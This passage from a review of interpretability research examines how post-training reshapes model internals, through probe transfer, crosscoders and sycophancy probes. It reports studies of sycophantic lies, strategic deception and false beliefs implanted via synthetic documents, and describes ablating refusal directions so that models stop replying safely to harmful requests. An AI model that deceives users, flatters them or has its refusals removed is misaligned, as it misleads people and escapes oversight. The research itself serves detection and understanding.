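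Other kinds of training lower CKA much more. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained four very small models from scratch, the largest with about 57 million parameters outside its embeddings, then fine-tuned all the weights to answer questions about who did what to whom in a sentence. CKA with the pretrained model fell to between 0.25 and 0.49 in the deeper layers and stayed high in the early ones. A CKA near 1 after reinforcement learning is therefore not a result that any tuning would give, although a tiny model trained on one narrow task is a poor guide to a large chat model.

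### Large changes and important ones

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, also found the largest changes late in the network, in roughly the last tenth of the layers. They used ordinary supervised fine-tuning, again without preference judgements, on single tasks: classifying sentiment, answering questions about a passage and translating English into French. The models ranged from GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters, to Llama-2-7B.

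Late changes seem to favour the wrapper hypothesis, but the layers that change most need not be the ones that matter most for performance. To find the important connections, the researchers used edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate how much the answer would change if one connection between two components carried its value from a corrupted input. For sentiment, the corrupted version of "a sometimes tedious film" hides the word "tedious". Keeping only the 400 highest-scoring connections preserved at least 90% of a model's performance in the settings they tested. Corrupting those 400 cut performance by 79% to 86%, compared with 44% to 67% for 400 random connections.

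The important connections clustered in a few layers, often not the ones where attention patterns had changed most. Li, Sen and colleagues conclude that the size of an internal change is only weakly related to its causal importance. A large late change may therefore affect the task less than a small earlier one. Corrupting random connections also does substantial damage, so the important ones are less isolated than the 90% figure suggests.

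We can also infer little about what a model has learned from how far it moved. Runwal and colleagues mid-trained Granite on two mixtures, one with scientific reasoning data and one without. Both moved the weights by about the same amount, 0.175 and 0.177 relative to their original size, but the two updates had a cosine similarity of only 0.52. After reinforcement learning, the model mid-trained with the science data scored 52.9% on a test of expert-level science questions, and the other scored 35.5%.

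### A harmful-request probe on eight successors

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, measured how far a direction moved and how well a probe transferred on the same prompts. He used four base models and two successors of each, a distilled reasoning model and the original developer's Instruct model. DeepSeek made the distilled models by supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 800,000 samples curated with its larger R1 model, without reinforcement learning. Llama's Instruct model was trained with both SFT and RLHF, so it comes closer to testing preference training but doesn't isolate it.

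The probe was a logistic regression that distinguished unsafe from safe requests, using activations averaged over the last eight tokens of the prompt. Tsatsos trained it on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in which both kinds contain the same alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, but the same question about a person is unsafe. He sorted the prompts into eight groups, trained on seven and tested on the eighth, so the test prompts were always of a type missing from the training data. Every model received the prompts without a chat template.

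He also measured the angle between each successor's safety direction (the difference of means between unsafe and safe prompts) and the base model's. The table shows the angles, the AUC of the base model's probe, and the AUC of a probe fitted on the successor.

| Base model | AUC on base | Distilled: angle | Distilled: base probe | Distilled: own probe | Instruct: angle | Instruct: base probe | Instruct: own probe |
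|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 |

Applying the base probe to a successor changed its AUC by between −0.011 and +0.027, and larger angles did not reliably lead to larger drops in AUC. The successor's own probe did better in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033, so the base probe missed a little of the available information. Tsatsos cautions that these results do not prove equivalence. The 95% intervals on the changes reach ±0.042, and they are too narrow because the eight test rounds share most of their training data.

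He repeated the test on a separate dataset, OR-Bench, using 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The AUC changes ranged from −0.015 to +0.053. But on the Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, the base probe's AUC was about 0.06 lower than that of a probe fitted on the Instruct model itself. These two models had become better at separating the prompts, and the base probe captured only part of the improvement.

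In the Llama pair, the safety direction turned by only 24 degrees, a cosine of about 0.91, and the base probe still worked. This supports the explanation that the base refusal direction failed in the same pair because tuning had changed how the model prepares a refusal but not how it represents harm, although the two experiments used different prompts, templates and token positions.

### What a rotation of 30 degrees costs

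A rotation of 30 degrees sounds large, but its expected effect on AUC is small. Suppose the probe's scores for safe and unsafe prompts form two normal distributions with the same standard deviation, and their averages lie d′ standard deviations apart. The difference between a random unsafe score and a random safe one then has an average of d′ and a standard deviation of √2. The chance that this difference is positive is the AUC:

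AUC = Φ(d′ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the noise is equal in all directions and the class difference turns by an angle θ away from the probe, the separation along the probe shrinks to d′ · cos θ, while the noise stays the same. Starting from a separation of 2.0, this gives the following values.

| Rotation | Separation along the old probe | AUC of the old probe |
|---|---|---|
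| 0° | 2.00 | 0.92 |
| 17° | 1.91 | 0.91 |
| 30° | 1.73 | 0.89 |
| 35° | 1.64 | 0.88 |
| 60° | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 90° | 0.00 | 0.50 |

A new probe would score 0.92 at every angle. The rotations Tsatsos measured would therefore lower an old probe's score by less than 0.05, which is close to the uncertainty of some of his results. His experiment shows that a rotation of this size does little harm, but it can't show how a probe would perform after a larger one.

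One reason the measured losses were even smaller is that the successors separated the two classes better than their base models did, which offset some of the loss. A probe fitted to the distilled Llama model reached an AUC of 0.930. Rotation by 35 degrees should have lowered the old probe's AUC to about 0.886, only 0.022 below its score on the base model, and the observed value was 0.897.

The old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation available in the distilled models, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. Part of the rotation may have been in directions that the probes' weights ignore. Tsatsos treats this result as exploratory because it rests on four models, and because in the Instruct versions the probes sometimes kept more than predicted and sometimes less.

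Thirty-eight control directions, built from labels unrelated to safety, were used to test whether distillation affected harmfulness in particular. Thirty-five came from dividing the eight prompt groups into two sets of four in every possible way. The other three depended on whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median. The safety direction turned slightly more than all 35 group directions in three of the four distilled models and slightly less in the fourth, by margins of about 0.01 in cosine. The direction for prompt length turned further than the safety direction in every model. Distillation therefore seems to have turned directions in general by a similar amount, with no special effect on harmfulness.

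### Wording and thresholds

A probe could transfer well because it detects alarming words, whose encoding tuning is unlikely to change much. Tsatsos tested this with a classifier that used only short sequences of characters from the prompt. Its AUC on XSTest was 0.728, well below the base probes' 0.878 to 0.931. On OR-Bench it reached 0.640, compared with 0.669 to 0.840 for the probes, and the Llama probe's advantage was only 0.03. At their default threshold, the base probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The representation that survived tuning therefore partly reflects how dangerous a request sounds.

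On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of those harmless prompts. The probes' AUC had barely changed, so their scores most likely shifted upward as a whole, as in the first worked example. A new threshold would correct this.

Tsatsos ran no steering test, so his results, unlike Du and colleagues' on truth, do not show whether the models use the direction.

### Why reinforcement learning moves so little

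In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also examined models that other researchers had trained from the same bases by reinforcement learning alone. On the same prompts, these models' activations had an average cosine of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, and the difference between the two was only 0.6% to 1.8% of the base activations' length. The base probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. For the distilled models, the cosine ranged from 0.79 to 0.96. The cosine between activations detects rotation, which CKA does not. Tsatsos dropped the reinforcement-learning models from the main study because their activations had changed too little to test whether a probe still works after such a change.

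Changes to the weights help explain the difference. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public checkpoints before and after individual training stages. They conclude that reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO and related methods, updates only about 5% to 30% of a model's parameters. Several of their comparisons isolate preference training. In the table, KTO learns from separate judgements of good and bad answers, SimPO is a version of DPO without a reference model, and GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm often used to train models for reasoning.

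| Starting model | Training stage | Weights left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, after SFT | DPO | 81.4% |
| Tülu 3 70B, after SFT | DPO | 95.2% |
| Llama-3 8B, after SFT | KTO | 81.2% |
| Eurus 7B, after SFT | KTO | 96.0% |
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | SimPO | 86.5% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, after instruction tuning | GRPO | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 base | GRPO | 86.0% |

The SFT stages that Mukherjee and colleagues examined left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged, so in a pipeline like Tülu's, most of the weights that differ between the base and final models changed during SFT. They also repeated DPO while updating only the weights that had changed in the first run. Every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value in the original run, so changes to the other weights had contributed almost nothing.

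"Unchanged" here means a difference of at most 0.00001 between weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Rounding to this format can erase small updates, so training may have updated more weights than the figures show.

The changed weights were also spread almost evenly through the network rather than concentrated near the output. The update to a typical weight matrix had nearly full rank, meaning it was not confined to a few directions. Many tiny changes can add up, as in Lee and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, so the sparsity of an update does not firmly limit how much one property can change.

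The updates seem to stay sparse because the training text is similar to what the model would already write. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91% of the weights unchanged, while DPO left only about 7% unchanged in models that had not first been through SFT on similar data. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run lowered the unchanged share only from 69.8% to 68.8%. Lee and colleagues had suspected that this penalty shaped the weight changes in GPT-2, but it seems to have little influence on how many weights change. The training method alone is therefore a poor guide to how far a model moves. Preference pairs written by a very different model could change most of the weights.

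### Isolating the preference stage

Comparing an SFT checkpoint with its DPO successor can show how preference training affects probes or activations only if DPO changed the model. *The Geometry of Learning* (2026) therefore left two public DPO checkpoints out of its averages. The Llama-3-8B checkpoint was almost identical to its starting model in the matrices measured, and the Qwen2.5-7B checkpoint matched the SFT version to four decimal places.

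*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured the effective rank of the activations after each stage, which is roughly the number of directions over which the activations spread. If they varied equally along 100 directions and not at all along the others, the effective rank would be 100. It rose during both SFT and DPO, then fell during the later reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The rise came with better performance on data like the training data and less robustness on other data. Effective rank does not identify the properties involved and, like CKA, it does not change when the activations are only rotated.

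In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave the four public stages of OLMo-2-7B prompts that paired names with tasks, added distracting text and then asked which task belonged to one of the names. The base model failed on 194 of 400 prompts, the SFT model on 58, the DPO model on 49 and the final Instruct model on 48. A new probe fitted at each stage identified the right task with an accuracy of 0.787 in the base model and 0.953 after SFT, then levelled off. Almost all the improvement in both the answers and the probe therefore came before preference training. Like the box-tracking task, though, this one tests how a model uses its prompt, not its stored facts.

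Ravulapalli and Chadha also tracked a version of Olmo 3 7B through reinforcement learning on code, where the activations did move. The score of a probe fitted on the base model and left unchanged fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. The gap of 0.078 suggests that the encoding had moved away from the old probe, and the refitted probe's decline suggests that the information had also become harder to read linearly. They warn that these two numbers cannot cleanly separate rotation from lost information. Another probe test on the same training run found no trend.

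This result makes it unsafe to assume that reinforcement learning generally moves activations as little as it did in the other studies. It comes from a single training run, and Ravulapalli and Chadha did not release the raw data for it with the paper. But the result is compatible with a CKA near 1, since the pairing of a name with a task may account for very little of the variance in a model's activations. Whether a statement is true could also account for very little of that variance.

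## Which features are shared and which are new after chat tuning

A probe tests a property the researcher chose in advance, and CKA mostly reflects the directions with the largest variance, so neither would reveal a small change that nobody thought to look for. Learned dictionaries may reveal such changes because they break a model's activations into thousands of candidate concepts without using labels. Researchers can then check which concepts the base and tuned models share and which appear only after tuning.

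### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

The most common kind of dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds an activation x as

x̂ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, called a feature or latent, and each z is the strength of that feature on the current token. The constant b is an offset. An encoder computes the strengths from x, and training brings x̂ as close to x as possible while keeping most strengths at zero. One version, TopK, keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. A dictionary with 65,536 features and a k of 100 therefore describes each activation with at most 100 features. This limit tends to make each feature represent a recognisable concept, such as Python programming. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

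A dictionary trained on the base model can also reconstruct the chat model's activations. If tuning created important directions that the dictionary lacks, the reconstruction should be worse than it is for the base model.

### A base model's dictionary on the chat model

Kissane and colleagues tried this on Mistral-7B in 2024. They trained one dictionary of about 131,000 features on the base model and another on the Instruct model, both at layer 16 and on ordinary text. They then replaced each model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much of the activations' variance the dictionary explained. They also measured how well the model still predicted text, using the share of its prediction loss that the dictionary recovered:

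(L₀ − L′) / (L₀ − L)

Here L is the model's normal loss, L′ is its loss with the reconstructed activations, and L₀ is its loss when those activations are all zero.

| Dictionary | Model | Normal loss | Loss with dictionary | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 1.51 | 1.63 | 98.71% | 68.1% |
| Chat | Base | 1.51 | 1.79 | 96.82% | 52.6% |
| Chat | Chat | 1.70 | 1.78 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
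| Base | Chat | 1.70 | 1.80 | 98.85% | 60.9% |

On the chat model, the base dictionary looks almost perfect by recovered loss but clearly worse by explained variance. This is partly because recovered loss is measured against setting the whole layer to zero, which raises the model's loss from 1.70 to 10.37. On that scale, an extra loss of 0.1 lowers the score by only about one percentage point. The measures are closer when we compare what the two dictionaries miss. The base dictionary leaves 16% more loss unrecovered and 27% more variance unexplained than the chat dictionary. The measures also differ because a direction can vary a lot without affecting the next token much.

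A dictionary can have a high recovery score and still raise the loss substantially. On the chat model's own replies to about 50 instructions, the base dictionary recovered 97.42% of the loss, but the loss tripled from 0.16 to 0.49. With the chat dictionary, the loss was 0.46, so most of the increase came from using a dictionary at all.

Transfer was worse in the other direction. The chat dictionary added 0.28 to the base model's loss, compared with 0.12 for the base model's own dictionary. Du and colleagues saw a similar asymmetry when they patched activations between models.

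These results exclude tokens with extremely large activations, which make up less than 1% of the total and are mostly text-start markers and newlines. Including them lowered the variance that the base dictionary explained in the chat model to 32.2%, but further training on just 5 million tokens of chat-model activations raised it back to 65.4%. Transfer failed on the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights are unusually different.

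### Old features in new contexts

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. They also separated the effect of the text from the effect of tuning. Giving the base model chat conversations instead of web text raised the unexplained variance by about 5%, and switching to the chat model on the same conversations added another 2–3% (both apparently percentage points). Most of the increase therefore came from the chat text, which the base dictionary had not seen in training.

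Dictionaries trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the base dictionaries, but they had also been trained on conversations. A dictionary trained on the base model's activations for the same conversations would be a fairer comparison. In Qwen2.5, the base dictionary lost little in any setting, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in the base model's training data.

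Transfer can also depend on layer depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Dictionaries trained on the base model transferred well to the instruction-tuned version at five layers but not at the deepest layer tested.

Good transfer might only mean that tuning barely changed the activations. To rule this out, Galichin and colleagues selected tokens of ordinary text on which the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. These made up 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth. On these tokens, the base dictionary's reconstruction of the chat activation had 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared error of simply using the base model's activation in its place. The two models also activated different features. The number of features active in both models, divided by the number active in either,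 was only 0.1 to 0.5. If each model activates 100 features, they share about 18 to 67.

Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that tuning changes when existing features are active and does not need to create new ones. Their results show that activation patterns shift, but they are weaker evidence that no new features appear. The reconstruction error is 30% to 70% as large as the change that tuning made, so it could contain new features. The overlap also needs a baseline, since a tiny change in an activation can swap one feature for another with almost the same direction.

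Their causal test concerned refusal in Gemma 2 2B. From the base dictionary, they picked the 64 features that responded more to harmful than harmless requests in the chat model, then repeated the selection using the base model's activations. Only five features appeared in both selections. They combined the features in each selection to approximate the chat model's refusal direction as closely as possible. Removing the approximation built from the chat model's selection cut the share of safe replies to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the true direction did. With the base model's selection, the share fell only to about 70%.

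The chat model's refusals therefore depend on a direction that old features can partly express. But the approximation had a cosine of 0.51 with the true direction, so it captured only about a quarter of the direction's squared length. The rest could come from old features outside the selection or from something new. The chat model also received its chat template while the base model received plain text, so some of the difference between the two selections may come from the prompt format.

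Galichin and colleagues cite other work that found similar reuse. Wang and colleagues identified misaligned-persona features in base models and found that later tuning amplified them. Ward and colleagues found a direction in a base model that induces backtracking, where a reasoning model goes back and corrects itself.

### Crosscoders and the relative-norm score

A base dictionary cannot list features that exist only in the chat model. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a dictionary that can, in what they presented as a preliminary note. A crosscoder processes the same text through both models and combines their activations into a single list of feature strengths. It then rebuilds each model's activation from that list with a separate set of directions:

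base reconstruction = b_base + Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(base)

chat reconstruction = b_chat + Σ fⱼ · dⱼ(chat)

The strength fⱼ is the same in both lines, but feature j has one direction for the base model and another for the chat model. If a feature helps to rebuild only the chat model's activations, its base direction should shrink to zero. The relative-norm score measures this from the lengths of the two directions:

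Δ = ½ · [1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖)]

The score compares the lengths of a feature's directions in the chat and base models. Equal lengths give 0.5. If the chat direction has length 1 and the base direction has length 0.1, the score is 0.95. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) label features with scores of at least 0.9 as chat-only, those up to 0.1 as base-only, and those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared. A shared feature can still have different directions in the two models, because the score depends only on length.

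### How shared features came to look chat-only

Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using a mixture of web text and conversations. With the original design, they found 3,176 chat-only features among 73,728, but most of these turned out not to be new.

The errors came from the way the original crosscoder keeps its features sparse. It adds an L1 penalty to the loss, which is the sum over features of

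fⱼ · (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

This penalty can erase a direction that the base model uses, an error that Minder and colleagues call complete shrinkage. For example, a feature might have a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.5 in the base model. With a squared reconstruction error and a penalty of 1 per unit of length, the best length is the true strength minus 0.5, so the chat direction gets length 0.5 and the base direction gets length 0. The score is then 1, although the true strengths would give 0.75.

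The crosscoder can also split one concept into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature, an effect called latent decoupling. In the simplest case, the concept is active on the same tokens in both models, with a strength and length of 1.

| | One shared feature | One base-only and one chat-only feature |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Exact | Exact |
| L1 penalty | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Active features | 1 | 2 |

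Both solutions have the same loss, so training does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of base-only and chat-only features whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of the pairs were mostly active on different texts. In some pairs, the two features were almost never active together, which suggests that both models encode the concept in the same way but use it in different contexts. This resembles feature drift, although each pair appeared in the crosscoder as one lost feature and one new one.

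### Latent Scaling and BatchTopK

To check whether a supposedly chat-only feature is missing from the base model, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. They take the feature's contribution to the chat model, f · d(chat), and find the multiple of it, β, that best fits the base model's activations. They do the same for the chat model's activations and calculate

ν = β(base) / β(chat)

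A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. Suppose that whenever the feature is active, the chat activations contain the concept at strength 1, while the base activations contain it 40% of the time at strength 0.5. The ratio is then 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. Fitting the feature to the base model's reconstruction error detects complete shrinkage, because the error contains the missing contribution. Fitting it to the reconstruction detects latent decoupling, because other features have already supplied the contribution.

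The remedy was to replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of inputs, an average of k per input. BatchTopK does not penalise the length of a direction, so it does not push weak base directions to zero. It also favours the shared feature in the table above, because that feature takes up one of the k places instead of two.

Minder and colleagues compared the two designs on five pairs of models. A feature is "false" here if it scored as specific to the tuned model but had a ratio ν above 0.6.

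| Model pair | L1: tuned-only features | L1: false | BatchTopK: tuned-only features | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

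In the Gemma pair, BatchTopK found 62,373 shared features, 134 chat-only ones and 5 base-only ones. Chat tuning seems to have removed almost none of the base model's features at this layer. But about 11,200 features belong to none of these groups, including any that are never active. Many of the shared features also changed direction, since only 61% had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between their base and chat directions.

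### The chat-only features of Gemma 2

Most of the surviving chat-only features that Minder and colleagues describe relate to how the model converses with a user. One is active when the user asks about the model's own experiences or feelings. Its strength reached 57 on "When were you scared?" but only 16 on the same question about people in general. Others respond to jokes, requests for a summary, missing information or the requested length of a reply. About 40% of the chat-only features are active mostly on template tokens.

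Several features relate to refusal, each with its own trigger. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, and another responds to stereotypes. The stereotype feature had a strength of 48 on a remark about disliking French people and 0 on a question about building a bomb. Adding the harmful-request feature to the chat model's activations made the model refuse to explain how to make cheese.

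One chat-only feature is active when the user states false information. The base models in Du and colleagues' experiments already had working truth directions, so tuning need not have taught the model to represent falsehood. The feature could combine an existing signal that a statement is false with new information that the user made it, so that the model can correct the user. Minder and colleagues concede that a crosscoder cannot tell a newly learned feature from an old one that tuning has made active in different contexts.

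### How much of the gap these features close

Minder and colleagues also measured how much of the difference between the models their features explain. They ran 512 conversations through the base model up to the middle layer, added selected chat features to its activations, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They compared the resulting output probabilities with the chat model's own using KL divergence, which the RLHF objective also uses to measure drift. The divergence with no features added is the full gap to close.

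Adding every feature in the dictionary closed 78% of the gap over the first nine tokens measured (excluding the first token of each reply) and 59% over full replies. The 3,176 features with the highest relative-norm scores in the BatchTopK crosscoder were split in half by score. Adding the higher-scoring half closed 50% of the early gap, while adding the lower-scoring half closed 6%. The score therefore does identify features that matter for chat behaviour. But the higher-scoring half contains 1,588 features, many more than the 134 that count as chat-only, so this result doesn't show the effect of those 134 alone.

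Inserting the chat model's full activations at template tokens (the markers between turns), with base activations everywhere else, worked at least as well as adding the best 1,588 features. Much of what chat tuning changes at this layer is therefore present at those tokens. The crosscoder also misses a lot, because over full replies, the part of the chat activations it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than all its features did. These results describe only what passes through the middle layer, since the upper layers always came from the chat model.

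### Supervised fine-tuning against reinforcement learning

The Gemma comparison uses a finished chat model, so it cannot isolate the effect of a single training stage. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) tuned Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B themselves, making an SFT version and a reinforcement learning version of each from the same mathematics data. SFT trained the models to imitate full written solutions, while reinforcement learning rewarded correct final answers and used no preference judgements. They trained crosscoders on each tuned model and its base model, and another on the base, SFT and reinforcement learning versions together.

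Most features were shared in every comparison. Shi and colleagues found that SFT produced many features that belonged almost entirely to the tuned model, while reinforcement learning produced few. The reinforcement learning result agrees with the small changes in activations that Tsatsos and Runwal and colleagues measured. But Shi and colleagues used an L1-type penalty, which Minder and colleagues had found makes some features falsely appear to belong only to the tuned model. Their result is therefore still good evidence that SFT changed the models more than reinforcement learning did, but it is much weaker evidence that SFT created new concepts.

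Shi and colleagues also report that the most distinctive features from supervised fine-tuning emerged early and then stayed the same, while those from reinforcement learning kept changing. They tracked these features with a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint. This result is hard to interpret because, as they warn elsewhere, features in separately trained crosscoders may not correspond to one another.

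Shi and colleagues then looked for features behind the reinforcement-learning models' improvement on general questions, such as science and common sense. They found 50 in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one. They tested only questions that the base models had failed, and strengthening these features in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56% of the answers, depending on the test. They take this as evidence that the base models already had the necessary knowledge. But guessing among four options would correct about 25% of the answers, so the lower scores are weak evidence.

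### Known changes that crosscoders miss

BatchTopK reduces false discoveries, but it can miss real changes because training favors shared features. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that reduces reconstruction error by 0.6 in each model, for a total of 1.2. Training therefore selects it over a chat-only feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. When they removed this bias, the crosscoder found more chat-only features, but the additional ones were more prone to latent decoupling.

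*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tests whether crosscoders miss changes from fine-tuning, using ten models fine-tuned in known, narrow ways. A method succeeded if it found a feature that matched the trained change and affected the model's behaviour. BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on five of the ten models with k = 200 and on four with k = 400. The paper's own method, which reserves part of the dictionary for differences between the models, succeeded on all ten. The models that both BatchTopK crosscoders missed include one trained on synthetic documents about abortion in Kansas. Slocum and colleagues used this type of training to implant false claims, so a standard crosscoder may miss changes that matter for a model's beliefs.

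### Comparisons of production models

Few dictionary comparisons of production models with their base versions have been published, and outside researchers cannot run them on closed models. Anthropic has published crosscoder results for base and fine-tuned versions of smaller models resembling Claude 3 Sonnet. In these results, features exclusive to one model tended to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to count as single concepts.

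*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026) reports representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a full production model much larger than the others discussed here. According to The Decoder, the model learned these patterns from human text, and post-training refined them and made some more active. This fits the idea that tuning adjusts existing features. But results for emotion concepts are weak evidence about factual ones, and tuning can change how active a representation is without creating a new feature.

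### What a count of new features can settle

The number of new features depends heavily on the dictionary. An independent crosscoder for the same Gemma pair, released with *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, had 265 chat-only features out of 16,384. Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder had 4.5 times as many features in total and 12 times as many chat-only features. The smaller crosscoder was also trained without Gemma's chat template, so it may have missed features that are active on template tokens.

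The number of chat-only features also depends on the cut-off, and nothing in the model determines which cut-off is right. In Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder, 134 features count as chat-only by the length of their directions, but 301 have Latent Scaling ratios below 0.2 and 979 have ratios below 0.4.

Features also may not correspond one-to-one with concepts. A large dictionary may split refusal into separate features for weapons, stereotypes and medical advice, making one change look like several. A small one may merge them or leave some in the reconstruction error. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) warns that counts from different SAEs are not directly comparable. In its tests on Gemma 3, the instruction-tuned model had more tool-specific features than the base model at 1 billion parameters, fewer at 270 million and almost the same number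 at 4 billion. The counts were also poor predictors of whether steering worked.

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with a dictionary trained before tuning and fine-tune it along with the model. This makes it easier to match features between the base and tuned models because each feature has a known predecessor, but a feature that changes a lot may now represent something else.

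Better methods mostly find features that the two models share and leave about a hundred or fewer chat-only features, so the thousands in the first crosscoders are not evidence that chat tuning rebuilt the model's concepts. This favours the wrapper hypothesis for concepts, but tuning could still have changed the model's beliefs without adding any features. If both models have a feature for false statements, tuning could change the verdict on a particular claim by making that feature inactive on it. The crosscoder would still list the feature as shared, so detecting the change would require comparing, claim by claim, how active the feature is in each model.

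## Sycophantic falsehoods and the geometry of truth

If tuning changes how a model represents some falsehoods, the change should be easiest to find where training rewards the model for asserting them. Training can reward sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, because people tend to rate agreeable answers highly. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying and colleagues tested whether models represent sycophantic answers in the same way as ordinary false statements. The representations were more alike in base models than in chat models, which is the clearest evidence so far that post-training changes part of how a model represents truth.

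### What counts as a sycophantic lie

Ying and colleagues used science and mathematics questions from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. They first asked the model each question on its own and treated the answer as its belief. They then asked it again after a short biography of an expert who prefers a particular answer, such as a Stanford physics professor with a doctorate from Princeton. If the model answers (A) without the biography but (D) when the professor prefers (D), the second answer counts as a sycophantic lie. Its honest counterpart has the same question and biography, but the professor prefers (A) and the model answers (A).

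The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement. It has to detect that the model has abandoned its own answer, or something correlated with that, such as a conflict between the user's answer and the model's.

The label also depends on the model's first answer, so if that answer is wrong, a response labelled a lie can be true. Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model first answered confidently or, in a second version, correctly, and got similar results. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gave in in only 8.5% of cases, and less often when its first answer was confident or correct.

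### Where ordinary truth probes fail

For comparison, Ying and colleagues collected true and false statements for five ordinary kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. There were about 1,200 for each of the first four kinds and 4,000 for ethics. In another dataset, the model was instructed to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement broke the instruction and counted as a lie. They also used earlier tests of strategic deception, such as one about insider trading.

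The probes were logistic regressions on activations averaged over the model's reply, at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. When the training and test examples were of the same kind, every probe had an AUC above 0.95. The ordinary truth probes also transferred well to other kinds of ordinary truth, with an AUC of 0.99 from definitions to facts about the world. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies and the pretend-dishonest statements. In the other direction, the sycophancy probe scored only 0.60 on definitions, and the pretend-dishonest probe scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths, so it tended to rank false statements above true ones.

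A single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. Ying and colleagues conclude that truth directions range from general ones that work everywhere to specific ones that work on a single kind of truth. They extracted several directions of both types. The first general direction classified between 85% and 100% of examples correctly, depending on the dataset.

But a probe that works everywhere may combine several unrelated signals. In the toy example below, the first number encodes whether a statement is true, and the second encodes whether the model has kept its own answer.

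| Example | Activation | Truth probe (1, 0) | Joint probe (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statement | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| False statement | (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 |
| Model keeps its answer | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Model gives way to the user | (0, −1) | 0 | −1 |

The joint probe classifies everything correctly, although nothing in the model represents truth in general. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions could be sums of this kind. The joint probe's success therefore shows that the chat model contains the information, but not that it represents a sycophantic answer as false.

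### Why Mahalanobis cosine similarity predicts transfer

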